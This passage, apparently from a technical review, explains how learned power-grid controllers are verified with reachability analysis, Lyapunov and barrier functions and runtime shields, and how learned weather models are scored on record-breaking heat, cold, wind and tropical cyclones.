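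Many verifiers use zonotopes instead, which are shapes built by adding line segments. A zonotope can rotate without growing, but disturbances and nonlinear equations add segments at every step. The verifier eventually has to merge some segments to keep the calculation manageable, which makes the enclosure looser.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) avoids these shapes by working backwards from failure to find every state from which the worst possible disturbances would lead to one. This gives much tighter results, but the set of states is usually computed on a mesh of points covering all possible states. At 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and ten need 10²⁰. The paper's taxiing aircraft example has three variables, while a model of even a small grid has hundreds.

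Lin and colleagues also allow for a controller that receives x + e instead of the exact state x, where e is an error of limited size. They let an imaginary adversary choose the worst error at every moment. If the frequency reading in the example can be off by up to 0.05 hertz, the controller's correction can be off by up to 0.02. The first enclosure then extends to 0.17 instead of 0.15, and the proof still holds. For a neural network, they use a verifier to bound its output over all the readings consistent with the true state, then let the adversary choose any output in that range.

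As with load ranges, a wider error bound covers more cases but makes the proof harder. Errors from a worn sensor might stay within a useful bound, but those from a broken sensor that reports zero, or from an attacker like the one Tjhay and colleagues trained, probably would not.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every path, as the energy of a pendulum does when friction slows it. Let x* be the equilibrium, the state in which the system would stay if undisturbed. The function V has to satisfy

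V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) < V(x) for every other x.

If these conditions hold throughout a region around x*, every path that starts close enough to x* returns to it. The proof requires the path to stay inside the region, so engineers usually certify only the states where V is below a chosen value, after checking that all those states lie in the region.

In the frequency example, V = x² works when there are no disturbances, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. With disturbances of up to 0.05, V is certain to fall only while the deviation is more than 0.1. The proof then shows only that the frequency settles to within about 0.1 hertz of nominal.

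Finding V is the hard part for a real grid. An engineer can train a neural network as V and use a verifier to search for a state where the conditions fail. The engineer adds that state to the training data, retrains the network, and repeats until the verifier finds no more. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance near the equilibrium, where the decrease in V approaches zero and a strict inequality is hard to prove.

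Another option is to restrict the controller so that every version of it is stable. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) does this for the slower control that brings frequency back to nominal after a disturbance. The controller must be a monotone neural network, meaning its output always moves in the same direction as its input. Any such controller eventually returns the grid to equilibrium, and reinforcement learning then searches for one that does so quickly and smoothly. Another theorem guarantees how fast the grid returns to equilibrium, but only under ideal conditions that can't be fully achieved in practice.

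The stability theorem does not limit how far the frequency dips before it recovers. The size of the dip appears only in the training objective, so a controller with this guarantee could still let the frequency fall far enough to cut off customers.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function limits the dip directly. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive at safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it, then shows that h can never fall below zero. In continuous time, a sufficient condition is

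dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. This lets the system move towards the boundary, but ever more slowly as it gets closer.

Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, use the barrier function h = 0.5² − x², where x is the frequency's deviation from nominal in hertz. With γ at 1 per second, a deviation of 0.4 hertz may grow by at most 0.11 hertz per second. At 0.49 hertz the limit is 0.01 hertz per second, and at 0.5 hertz the deviation may not grow at all. Meeting these limits proves safety but not stability, because the frequency never has to return to nominal.

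The condition is useful only if every safe state has a permitted action that satisfies it, even under the worst disturbance. If a large power station trips and the remaining generators are already at full output, no controller can keep the frequency above the boundary. Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for whether such an action always exists, which compares the most the equipment can do with what the condition requires.

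Delays in the equipment complicate the calculation. A command to a generator must pass through its control system and overcome the machine's inertia before the frequency responds. Albustami and colleagues therefore had to differentiate h three times for frequency, and four or five times for voltage, before the command appeared in the equation. Each extra derivative requires another assumption about how smoothly the load changes.

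Engineers can also use barrier functions to correct a controller's actions in real time. Albustami and colleagues do this in addition to proving safety in advance.

### Proofs on grid models

Albustami and colleagues found that earlier work on learned grid controllers usually took one of two shortcuts. Some studies learned the Lyapunov or barrier function from data without ruling out gaps in it. Others based their proofs on a simplified grid model that omits the power-flow equations. Such a model has no bus voltages, so the proof can't cover voltage limits. Reachability proofs with the full equations had covered grids of 14 and 30 buses, but without a real-time safety filter in the loop.

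Their own proofs include such a filter, wrapped around the grid's conventional controls. On a test system with four generators, they proved that the generator voltages stay between 0.95 and 1.05 pu for 1.5 seconds while load rises by 2%. On a 39-bus grid, they proved that all ten generators stay within about 0.1 hertz of nominal for 2.5 seconds during a similar rise. The second proof took about eight minutes. A 140-bus model was too large for even the preparatory algebra to finish in a practical time.

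These are mild disturbances. When load rose by 20%, the simulated 39-bus grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter and kept running for the full 3.8 seconds with it. But the voltage still went outside its limits, so the run could not be certified as safe. The method also doesn't cover equipment that switches abruptly at a limit, or most protection logic.

The proofs reveal little about how well the filter chooses its commands, because they require the grid to be safe even if it chooses badly. If the filter is expected to stay idle, the verifier assumes that it does nothing. Otherwise, the verifier allows any command within the filter's limits. This is a sensible way to get a valid proof, but it can succeed only when the disturbance is small enough that the filter's choice hardly matters.

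Even the range of disturbances was difficult to specify. Albustami and colleagues first limited only how abruptly the load could change, but a load that kept changing at the permitted extreme for 1.5 seconds would have grown to about 4,000 times its normal size. They then assumed instead that the load would stay within about 1% of a forecast.

Maiti and Dey (2024), in *Smart Grid Security*, verified a learned controller, but their proof doesn't cover the closed loop of controller and grid. The controller defends grids of 14, 37 and 39 buses against cyberattacks by deciding when to disconnect customers or generators. In one simulated attack, conventional protection disconnected all the affected generation after 2.5 seconds, too late to prevent damage to customers' equipment. The learned controller prevented the damage by disconnecting 15% after 1.1 seconds.

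To verify the agent, Maiti and Dey computed every output its neural network could produce for a range of measurements and checked whether any of them was unsafe. But the outputs are commands to circuit breakers and generators, while the unsafe set is a range of frequencies. Working out what frequency a command would produce requires a model of the grid, which the verification algorithm doesn't include. The calculation therefore checks the neural network alone, like those in the previous section. The evidence that the agent keeps the frequency safe comes from simulation.

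Maiti and Dey also relaxed the specification. They had trained the agent to keep the frequency between 59.5 and 60.5 hertz, but the verifier found counterexamples for that range. The agent passed only after they redefined unsafe as below 58 or above 62 hertz, the levels at which customers' equipment suffers damage. A drop to 58.5 hertz would satisfy the new specification, even though the conventional protection settings they list would already have cut off customers at 59.3 hertz and again at 58.9.

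For distribution grids, *On the Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Solution for Intelligent Operation* (2022) looks for ellipsoids of grid states in which a learned policy's solution is guaranteed to be feasible. It uses random samples to estimate how much of the true feasible space the ellipsoids cover. The Utah Smart Energy Laboratory's *Test Systems Data* (2022) lists grids of 13, 33 and 123 buses for a follow-up paper. An operator can quickly check whether the current state lies inside an ellipsoid. But guaranteeing safety over time would also require proving forward invariance, meaning that the policy's actions keep the grid inside the ellipsoid.

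### Covering the time between measurements

A controller that acts every five minutes gets no measurements in between. Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2023) show in *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* that a stricter rule, checked only at the measurements, can guarantee that a limit holds continuously. They write both the rule and the limit in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or at the next step.

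Their first limit is that no line may stay overloaded for more than ten minutes. Measurements come every five minutes, and a stricter rule guarantees the limit by requiring any overload seen at one measurement to be gone by the next. Suppose a line is normal at 14:00, overloaded at 14:05 and normal at 14:10. The overload started after 14:00 and ended by 14:10, so it lasted less than ten minutes. An overload that starts and ends between two measurements lasts less than five minutes.

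The stricter rule sometimes rejects safe behaviour. An overload that starts at 14:04 and ends at 14:12 lasts only eight minutes, but the controller detects it at both 14:05 and 14:10, so the rule counts it as a violation.

Blackouts are simpler to rule out. If every blackout lasts longer than the gap between measurements, and no measurement shows a customer without power, then no blackout has happened. Cheng and colleagues assume that restoring supply takes even longer than the overload limit, which seems reasonable for a serious blackout but excludes brief interruptions.

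On a small simulated grid, a controller trained by reinforcement learning satisfied the stricter overload rule with an estimated probability of 0.8912. The probability of satisfying the continuous limit is provably at least as high, but the 0.8912 itself is a statistical estimate from simulated runs. It is also far too low for a real grid, unless most of the violations were harmless overloads like the eight-minute one.

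The ten-minute limit doesn't restrict the size of an overload, so a brief surge would satisfy it even if it were large enough to trip a line immediately. Five-minute measurements are also too far apart to protect frequency, which can collapse in seconds. Albustami and colleagues, whose filter acts every 20 milliseconds, instead prove that the largest possible violation between measurements shrinks in proportion to the interval.

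### Inferring safety on large grids from small ones

Formal proofs take much more computation on large grids, so one shortcut is to prove a property on small grids and assume that it also holds on large ones. Han, Xu and Zhang (2025) take a similar approach in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*. They study the stability of the grid itself, not of a learned controller, but a proof about a controller on small grids would also not guarantee that the property holds on large ones.

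One approach is to train an energy function, a kind of Lyapunov function, that is meant to work for any grid built from the same types of component. The function uses nine small neural networks. One network handles every generator bus, another handles every line, and others handle pairs of buses. The function averages their contributions, so it applies to a grid of any size without retraining.

The first round of training used 200 small grids of 6 to 15 buses and 50 medium ones of 50 to 99. On the small grids, a solver checked the energy conditions over the whole range of states and parameters, with a small tolerance near equilibrium. On the medium grids, Han and colleagues checked only samples. They argue that because the same networks appear in every grid, passing both checks means that a rigorous guarantee for the medium grids "can be almost assured".

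Their own results show that passing both checks was poor evidence about other grids. After a function passed both, they validated it on 50 unseen small grids and 100 unseen grids of at least 200 buses, with 100 million samples for each large grid, and it failed. They added more grids to the training set and tried again, and it passed only after three failures. Each failed version had proofs on small grids and clean samples on medium ones, though the failures don't show that those versions were wrong on the medium grids.

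The final validation could also miss failures, even with 100 million samples. On a 200-bus grid, more than 800 states and parameters can vary. If the conditions fail only when 20 particular variables are all in the top tenth of their ranges, the failures occupy 10⁻²⁰ of the space, and the samples would almost certainly miss them.

In a second experiment, a learned condition transferred badly to larger networks. Han and colleagues trained a test for microgrids, which are small local networks, that is supposed to guarantee stability if every bus passes it. The version trained on a 4-bus microgrid was right in every sampled case on that microgrid, but its guarantee held in only 63% of sampled cases on a 33-bus microgrid and 7% on a 123-bus one. The version trained on the 123-bus microgrid worked on all three, and in 40 of 42 cases when one bus was removed from the 123-bus microgrid. The energy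 function had far more varied training, so it should transfer better, but its proofs also come from the smallest grids.

Reusing the same networks doesn't rule out a failure that appears only in large grids. Suppose one bus in every grid always lowers the total energy by 1 unit per second, and each of the others can raise it by up to 0.01. The energy then always falls by at least 0.86 units per second with 15 buses and at least 0.02 with 99, but with 200 it can rise by up to 0.99. Every check on the small and medium grids would pass. Random samples of the large grid would probably pass too, because the energy rises only when the other 199 buses average more than half their maximum at the same time.

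Extending a result from small grids to large ones requires a theorem that connects the sizes. One way is to split the change in energy into local parts, each depending only on a bus and its neighbours, and prove that no part can be positive. The total then can't be positive, however many buses there are. Small grids would be enough for this proof, as long as they included every arrangement of neighbours found in the large ones. The proof would fail in the example above because most of the local parts can be positive.

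The energy function doesn't fit this pattern as it stands, because it includes a term for every pair of buses, whether or not a line connects them. A 15-bus grid has 105 pairs and a 200-bus grid has 19,900. Removing the distant pairs might make a local proof possible, but the proof would probably apply to fewer grids. Han and colleagues note that existing local stability conditions tend to be conservative, meaning that many stable grids don't satisfy them.

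## How learned weather forecasts are tested on events without precedent

Weather forecasters also have to decide how far to trust learned models on events missing from the training data, such as record heat and the strongest storms. They score each forecast against what happened instead of relying on proofs.

Traditional forecasts come from numerical weather prediction, in which a computer uses the equations of physics to step the atmosphere forward in time from its current state. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Developers usually train the network on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeatedly takes its own output as the next input.

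*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies of how well learned and physics-based models forecast extremes. Learned models score higher on general accuracy, but those scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. For example, Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets.

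### Why forecasts are easy to check

A forecaster can check a five-day forecast five days later. Because the forecast has no effect on the weather, the observed weather is a fair test of every model that predicted it, whereas a grid operator's log shows only the result of the action taken. The US National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts of storm track, intensity and formation after each season.

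Learned models have done well in live hurricane forecasting, where nobody can tune a model to the outcome in advance. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), DeepMind's hurricane model had the most accurate track forecasts of any publicly available guidance up to September 2026, ahead of the Hurricane Center's forecasts for the second season running.

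Comparing a learned model's forecast with a physics-based forecast for the same day helps to explain why the learned model missed a storm. If both models missed it, the observations available at the time may not have been enough to predict it. If only the learned model missed it, the error probably comes from that model. Researchers can also find more test cases by looking worldwide, since a town may break its heat record only once in decades, but a record is broken somewhere every month. They can also make a past storm unprecedented for a model by removing every similar storm from the training data.

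The reference data used to score forecasts are often not independent of the models being tested. Most global studies use either ERA5, on which the learned models trained, or ECMWF's operational analysis, from which its physics-based forecasts start. The first can favour the learned models and the second the physics-based ones. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which changing the reference could reverse the ranking on cyclone intensity, and they warn that models that do well against ERA5 may have no advantage when compared with weather station measurements.

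### Proper scores and calibration

A score for probability forecasts should give forecasters no reason to misstate what they believe. Let S(F, y) be the penalty for issuing the forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. The score is proper if, for every F and G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when Y follows G.

In other words, a forecaster who believes G can't expect to do better by stating something else.

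The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). It is proper, meaning that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30% and states a probability q. The expected penalty is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 0%. If the penalty were the absolute difference, its expected value would be 0.3 + 0.4q, and the forecaster would do best by stating 0%. For rare disasters, such an improper score would reward a model for never giving a warning.

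The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. It is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the observed value is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is simply the absolute error.

Suppose a model produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same day, with temperatures of 34, 36 and 38 °C, and the actual temperature reaches 38. F is 1/3 between 34 and 36 degrees and 2/3 between 36 and 38, so the CRPS is 2 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)² = 1.11. A single forecast of 36 would score 2. If the temperature had reached only 36, the ensemble would have scored 0.44 and the single forecast a perfect 0. If all three temperatures are equally likely, the ensemble has the better average score,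 0.89 compared with 1.33 for the single forecast, because it represents the uncertainty correctly.

Calibration means that events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Of all the days given a 30% chance of rain, about 30% should be wet. For an ensemble of 49 members, the observation should be equally likely to fall in any of 50 positions: below all the members, between any two neighbours, or above them all. If it falls outside the ensemble too often, the members are too similar, and if it falls above them too often, the forecasts are too low.

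Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run chance of rain every day is calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones. Proper scores account for both calibration and the ability to make that distinction. Calibration is also slow to check for rare events, since if 10,000 calibrated forecasts each give a 0.1% chance of a record, only about ten records should occur.

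### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the days when an extreme event occurred gives the wrong answer, even with a proper score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" under such a test.

They show this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes that have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which accounts for a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part. A perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and the spread of the rest. A second forecaster gives the long-run distribution every time. A third, the "extremist", knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast.

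| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the largest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.06. The perfect forecasts for them average only 0.69, which is 1.37 too low, while the extremist's average 3.19, which is 1.13 too high. Even a perfect forecaster underestimates extremes if the tester picks them out afterwards, because the unpredictable part of such large outcomes has usually pushed them up.

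The problem is worst when the outcome is hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the predictable part of the outcome large enough, the perfect forecaster scored best on extreme events too.

One remedy is to select cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. If a good forecaster predicts 40 °C on 100 days, the temperature on those days should average about 40 °C. The extremist would fail this check because the outcomes would average 2.5 °C below the forecasts. But a model that never predicts a record would provide no record forecasts to check, so this check can't replace counting the records a model missed.

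The threshold-weighted CRPS scores every day but integrates only over values above a threshold, so no cases have to be selected. With a threshold of 37 °C, the three-member ensemble scores 0.44 on a day that reaches 38 and 0.11 on a day that reaches 36. A forecaster who always predicts 38 scores 0 on the hotter day and 1 on the milder one. If 34, 36 and 38 are equally likely, the ensemble averages 0.22 and the constant forecast 0.67. *Forecaster's Dilemma* found no obvious remedy of this kind for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one.

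Weighting shows that the extremist is a poor forecaster, but it barely separates the perfect forecaster from the one who always states the long-run distribution. Their scores in the table are 0.018 and 0.019. Most outcomes are nowhere near the threshold and add little to either score, so a tester still needs a great many cases to tell the two apart. In several of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, weighted scores were no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecaster.

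### Forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) identified records in 244,450 grid cells covering the world's land except Antarctica. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the learned models' training period. They counted anything beyond those values in a test year as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

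These events are not independent, since one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells and on several days. To reduce the repetition over time, Zhang and colleagues also compared the models using only the largest record in each cell each month, and the ranking hardly changed.

The test compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi were more accurate than HRES on temperature at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three learned models were more accurate on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than all three at nearly every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar.

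The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if the forecasts for each location had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data. They also predicted too few records. HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly, and its errors on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew.

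Some of this pattern would appear even in perfect forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues chose the cases by outcome. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the perfect forecast falls short by two-thirds of the outcome on average, so its error also grows linearly with the size of the event. But HRES was tested on the same cases and fell short by much less. Its advantage was also largest at short lead times, when the weather is most predictable and the forecaster's dilemma should matter least.

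To check for the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on the occasions when both predicted a record. HRES was again more accurate, though on a much smaller set of cases. Because this comparison leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict, they also measured precision, the share of predicted records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that were predicted. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, so its advantage didn't come from predicting records too often.

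Catching more extremes can be worth some extra false alarms, depending on who uses the forecast. Messori and colleagues cite an economic comparison of HRES with AIFS, ECMWF's learned model. HRES caught more of the extremes but gave more false alarms. It was more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the losses it prevents, while AIFS was more valuable where protection is expensive.

The record test favoured the learned models in two ways. Their starting data included observations made up to nine hours after the nominal start time, compared with three hours for HRES. GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 also came from a version trained on data up to 2019, so some of the records may not have been new to it.

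The reference data may have favoured HRES. Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, in which the records found in ERA5 tended to be slightly milder. They repeated the test with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, scoring every model against the operational analysis, and HRES still outperformed them. But the change of reference raised the number of wind records from 53,345 to 338,235, possibly because the operational analysis has finer resolution. Many of those records may therefore reflect more detailed data rather than unprecedented wind.

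The learned models also tended to make errors on the same events, so agreement among several of them would give limited reassurance about a forecast of a record-breaking event. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advised against relying solely on AI for high-risk applications.

### Retraining a model without strong cyclones

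The record test can't show how much of the learned models' difficulty comes from missing training data, because record-breaking weather may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, isolated the effect of missing data by deliberately removing data from the training set. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

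Sun and colleagues used FourCastNet, a learned model that needs little enough compute to retrain many times. Cyclone strength runs from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. The team removed every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which took out a quarter of the training data and roughly eliminated Categories 3 to 5. To rule out the smaller amount of data as the cause of any failure, they trained a control version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong cyclones kept. They also trained one version without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only, and another without them in the North Atlantic only.

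The researchers trained each of the five versions, including the original, five times from different random starting weights. Each training run took about a week on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, running each forecast from 51 slightly different starting states.

The results for Hurricane Lee in 2023 were typical. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from the original version, and nearly all of those from the control, reached the Category 5 range (below 970 hectopascals), though about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals. When Sun and colleagues started this version from storms that were already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that they would weaken, and nothing in its forecasts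 indicated that they were wrong.

The usual scores would not have revealed the problem. The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Checking whether wind speed and pressure gradient balance, as they must in a real cyclone, would not have helped much either, because the forecasts violated this balance near the storm's centre whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones.

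The versions whose training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean did much better. They predicted that the test storms in that ocean would intensify, often well into the Category 5 range. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong cyclones there did about as well as the original. It could evidently apply what it had learned from storms in other oceans.

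The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included mid-latitude storms with pressures just as low, but the model could not learn to forecast strong tropical cyclones from them. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their winds follow a different pattern. The model needed examples of storms that behave in the same way as those it had to forecast.

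This is stronger evidence about cause than the record test, because the versions differed only in their training data and random starting weights. But it covers one fairly old model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues speculate that other learned models will have the same limitation because they learn in much the same way.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

A learned model predicted the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, although its training data contained no local precedent. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues averaged the rainfall over a 100 by 100 kilometre square around the city (*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, 2025). This average peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours in ERA5, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for the same area in the training data.

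GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing well, but its five-day forecast reached only about 25 millimetres. Its one-day forecast reached 44 millimetres, above anything in the local training data, so Sun and colleagues attribute the weak five-day forecast mainly to smoothing, not to the rarity of the event. A model trained to minimise squared error is penalised twice for putting heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once where it forecast the rain and once where the rain fell. Spreading the rain out reduces this penalty but also lowers the peak.

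Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a network could predict a storm stronger than any in its training data for the same area. It could extrapolate from weaker storms there, or it could learn from equally strong storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. FourCastNet seems to have done the latter across oceans. The training data for the rest of the Northern Hemisphere contained many storms with similar dynamics to the Dubai storm and at least as much rain. Sun and colleagues also traced which inputs affected GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai. These inputs covered much of the globe, so the network could in principle have drawn on distant storms.

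Translocation is plausible but unproven. Proving it would require retraining GraphCast without those other storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive. Their evidence against extrapolation is also open to question. They took the five wettest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023, each with at least about 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, and found that GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. GraphCast had trained on storms with up to 126 millimetres, so rarity alone can't explain the shortfall. But because they picked these storms for their rainfall, even a perfect forecaster would probably have underestimated them.

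Dubai is also a single case, and it doesn't show an advantage over physics. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the storm fairly accurately too.

### Probabilistic models and the cyclones of 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic models, which give one forecast for each day. Developers often train these to minimise squared error, which favours forecasts close to the average of the possible outcomes. Newer probabilistic models produce an ensemble of forecasts, and developers train some of them directly on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Zhang and colleagues thought probabilistic models would probably have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since they learn from the same ERA5 data.

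Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested this new generation of models on tropical cyclones. Their main comparison, covering 53 storms from 2025, compared two probabilistic models from Google DeepMind, GenCast and the newer FGN, with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Each model produced 49 alternative forecasts for every storm, running for up to 15 days.

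To score the tracks, Chalumeau and colleagues turned the 49 predicted positions into a map of probability density and took the density at the storm's actual position. The score is the negative logarithm of that density, so it is lower, and better, when the forecasts are concentrated around the right place. This is fairer than measuring the error of the average track. If half of the predicted tracks pass east of an island and half pass west, the average track might cross the island even though none of the predicted tracks does.

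FGN had a better track score than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough usable forecasts, and GenCast did for 78%. FGN was also better at placing the strongest winds and lowest pressures. Measured by CRPS, both learned models had a larger advantage over IFS-ENS around cyclones than across the whole globe, which is evidence against the view that learned models are good only at ordinary weather.

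But FGN and GenCast still underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference. Some underestimation is likely for all three models because the storms were chosen for having reached hurricane strength. The reference was ECMWF's operational analysis, which may favour ECMWF's own ensemble, IFS-ENS. Cyclone winds are even weaker in ERA5 than in the operational analysis, and the learned models' winds remained close to ERA5's despite further training on that analysis. Chalumeau and colleagues suspect that the original training data still influences the models, but they didn't test this directly.

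The learned ensembles also produced too narrow a range of forecasts. Over the storms' path, the strongest winds fell outside that range too often, and more often above it than below. The range from IFS-ENS was too wide. The learned ensembles' error is more dangerous for someone deciding whether to prepare for the worst, because their forecasts understate both the wind speeds and the uncertainty.

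The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, because it includes only storms that happened. The track score leaves out forecasts in which the storm never appears. Chalumeau and colleagues counted these separately and found that the storm appeared in about 79% of FGN's forecasts and 66% of IFS-ENS's. A model that predicted too many cyclones would do well on this count, so the count can't show whether FGN gives the right probability of a cyclone forming.

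In live forecasts, too, some learned models predict a hurricane's track well but not its intensity. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AIFS predicted tracks better than ECMWF's physics-based model in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. It also reports that DeepMind's hurricane model performed best that season, so learning from data may not always lead to poor intensity forecasts.

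Two other studies from October 2026 challenge the conclusion about records more directly. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four probabilistic learned models with IFS-ENS over land in 2022. It scored them with the Brier score and a CRPS weighted towards values beyond the local record, and included every eligible case so that false alarms counted as well as misses. The learned models did better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time from two to ten days, and their advantage on heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reached the same conclusion for heat with FGN and GenCast, using forecasts for the same year on a finer grid.

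These results mean that Zhang and colleagues' conclusion no longer holds for learned models in general, though it still applies to the deterministic models they tested. Their expectation that probabilistic models would also fall behind on records looks wrong for temperature. It is unclear how much of the change comes from better models, because the newer studies also used a different year, a different physics-based model for comparison and different scores. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, which may favour the learned models. They also used a 1.5-degree grid, with cells up to about 170 kilometres wide, which smooths out local peaks.

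Physics-based forecasts still have an advantage on peak winds, and the newer studies don't settle whether a learned model can predict something with no precedent anywhere. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may be common in another, so a model could predict it by translocation, applying what it learned from the other place. FGN's training data also included strong cyclones, so its success in 2025 doesn't show that it could predict such storms without having trained on any. Testing that would require repeating the withheld-cyclone experiment on a probabilistic model. The original experiment took about 700 days of processor time, and retraining FGN even once would mean training its four separate networks from scratch.

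## Checking each action while the controller runs

Because a grid controller's mistakes take effect at once, some engineers put a runtime shield between the controller and the grid. The shield is a separate program that blocks or replaces dangerous actions.

If the shield works, engineers don't have to verify the neural network. Take the town with three 100-megawatt lines, whose controller never starts the power plant when two lines are out. If two lines fail when demand is 150 megawatts, the controller proposes doing nothing. The shield calculates that the last line would carry all 150 megawatts, so it starts the plant at its full 120 megawatts, which leaves 30 on the line. This works even if the engineers don't know about the controller's fault, but they have to trust the shield's calculation, the line's rating and the fallback action.

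*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same argument about powerful models that engineers have only partly verified. Retraining the controller restarts its operating record, but any proof about the shield still holds. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) adds that building a shield generally takes fewer resources than formally verifying the network. It usually requires only the network's inputs and outputs, so a utility could shield a controller from a vendor that keeps the weights secret.

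### How a shield works

A shield against line overloads goes through the same steps at every decision:

1. The policy receives the state of the grid and proposes an action.
2. The shield runs a fast power-flow calculation for the grid as it would be after that action.
3. It divides the predicted flow on each line by the line's rating. If the highest result is below a threshold, such as 0.98, the action goes ahead.
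4. Otherwise, the shield substitutes another action. This could be the safe action that differs least from the proposal, or a fixed fallback such as doing nothing.

Some shields are only a few lines of code. Shi and colleagues give one for a small drone with tilt angle η and rate of rotation ω. It computes a command that they proved safe, κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω, and replaces the network's command with κ if the two differ by more than 0.59. An earlier method needed a fourth-degree polynomial for the same task. Across their test systems, the simpler shields took less than half as long to run as the earlier method's and intervened about a third less often.

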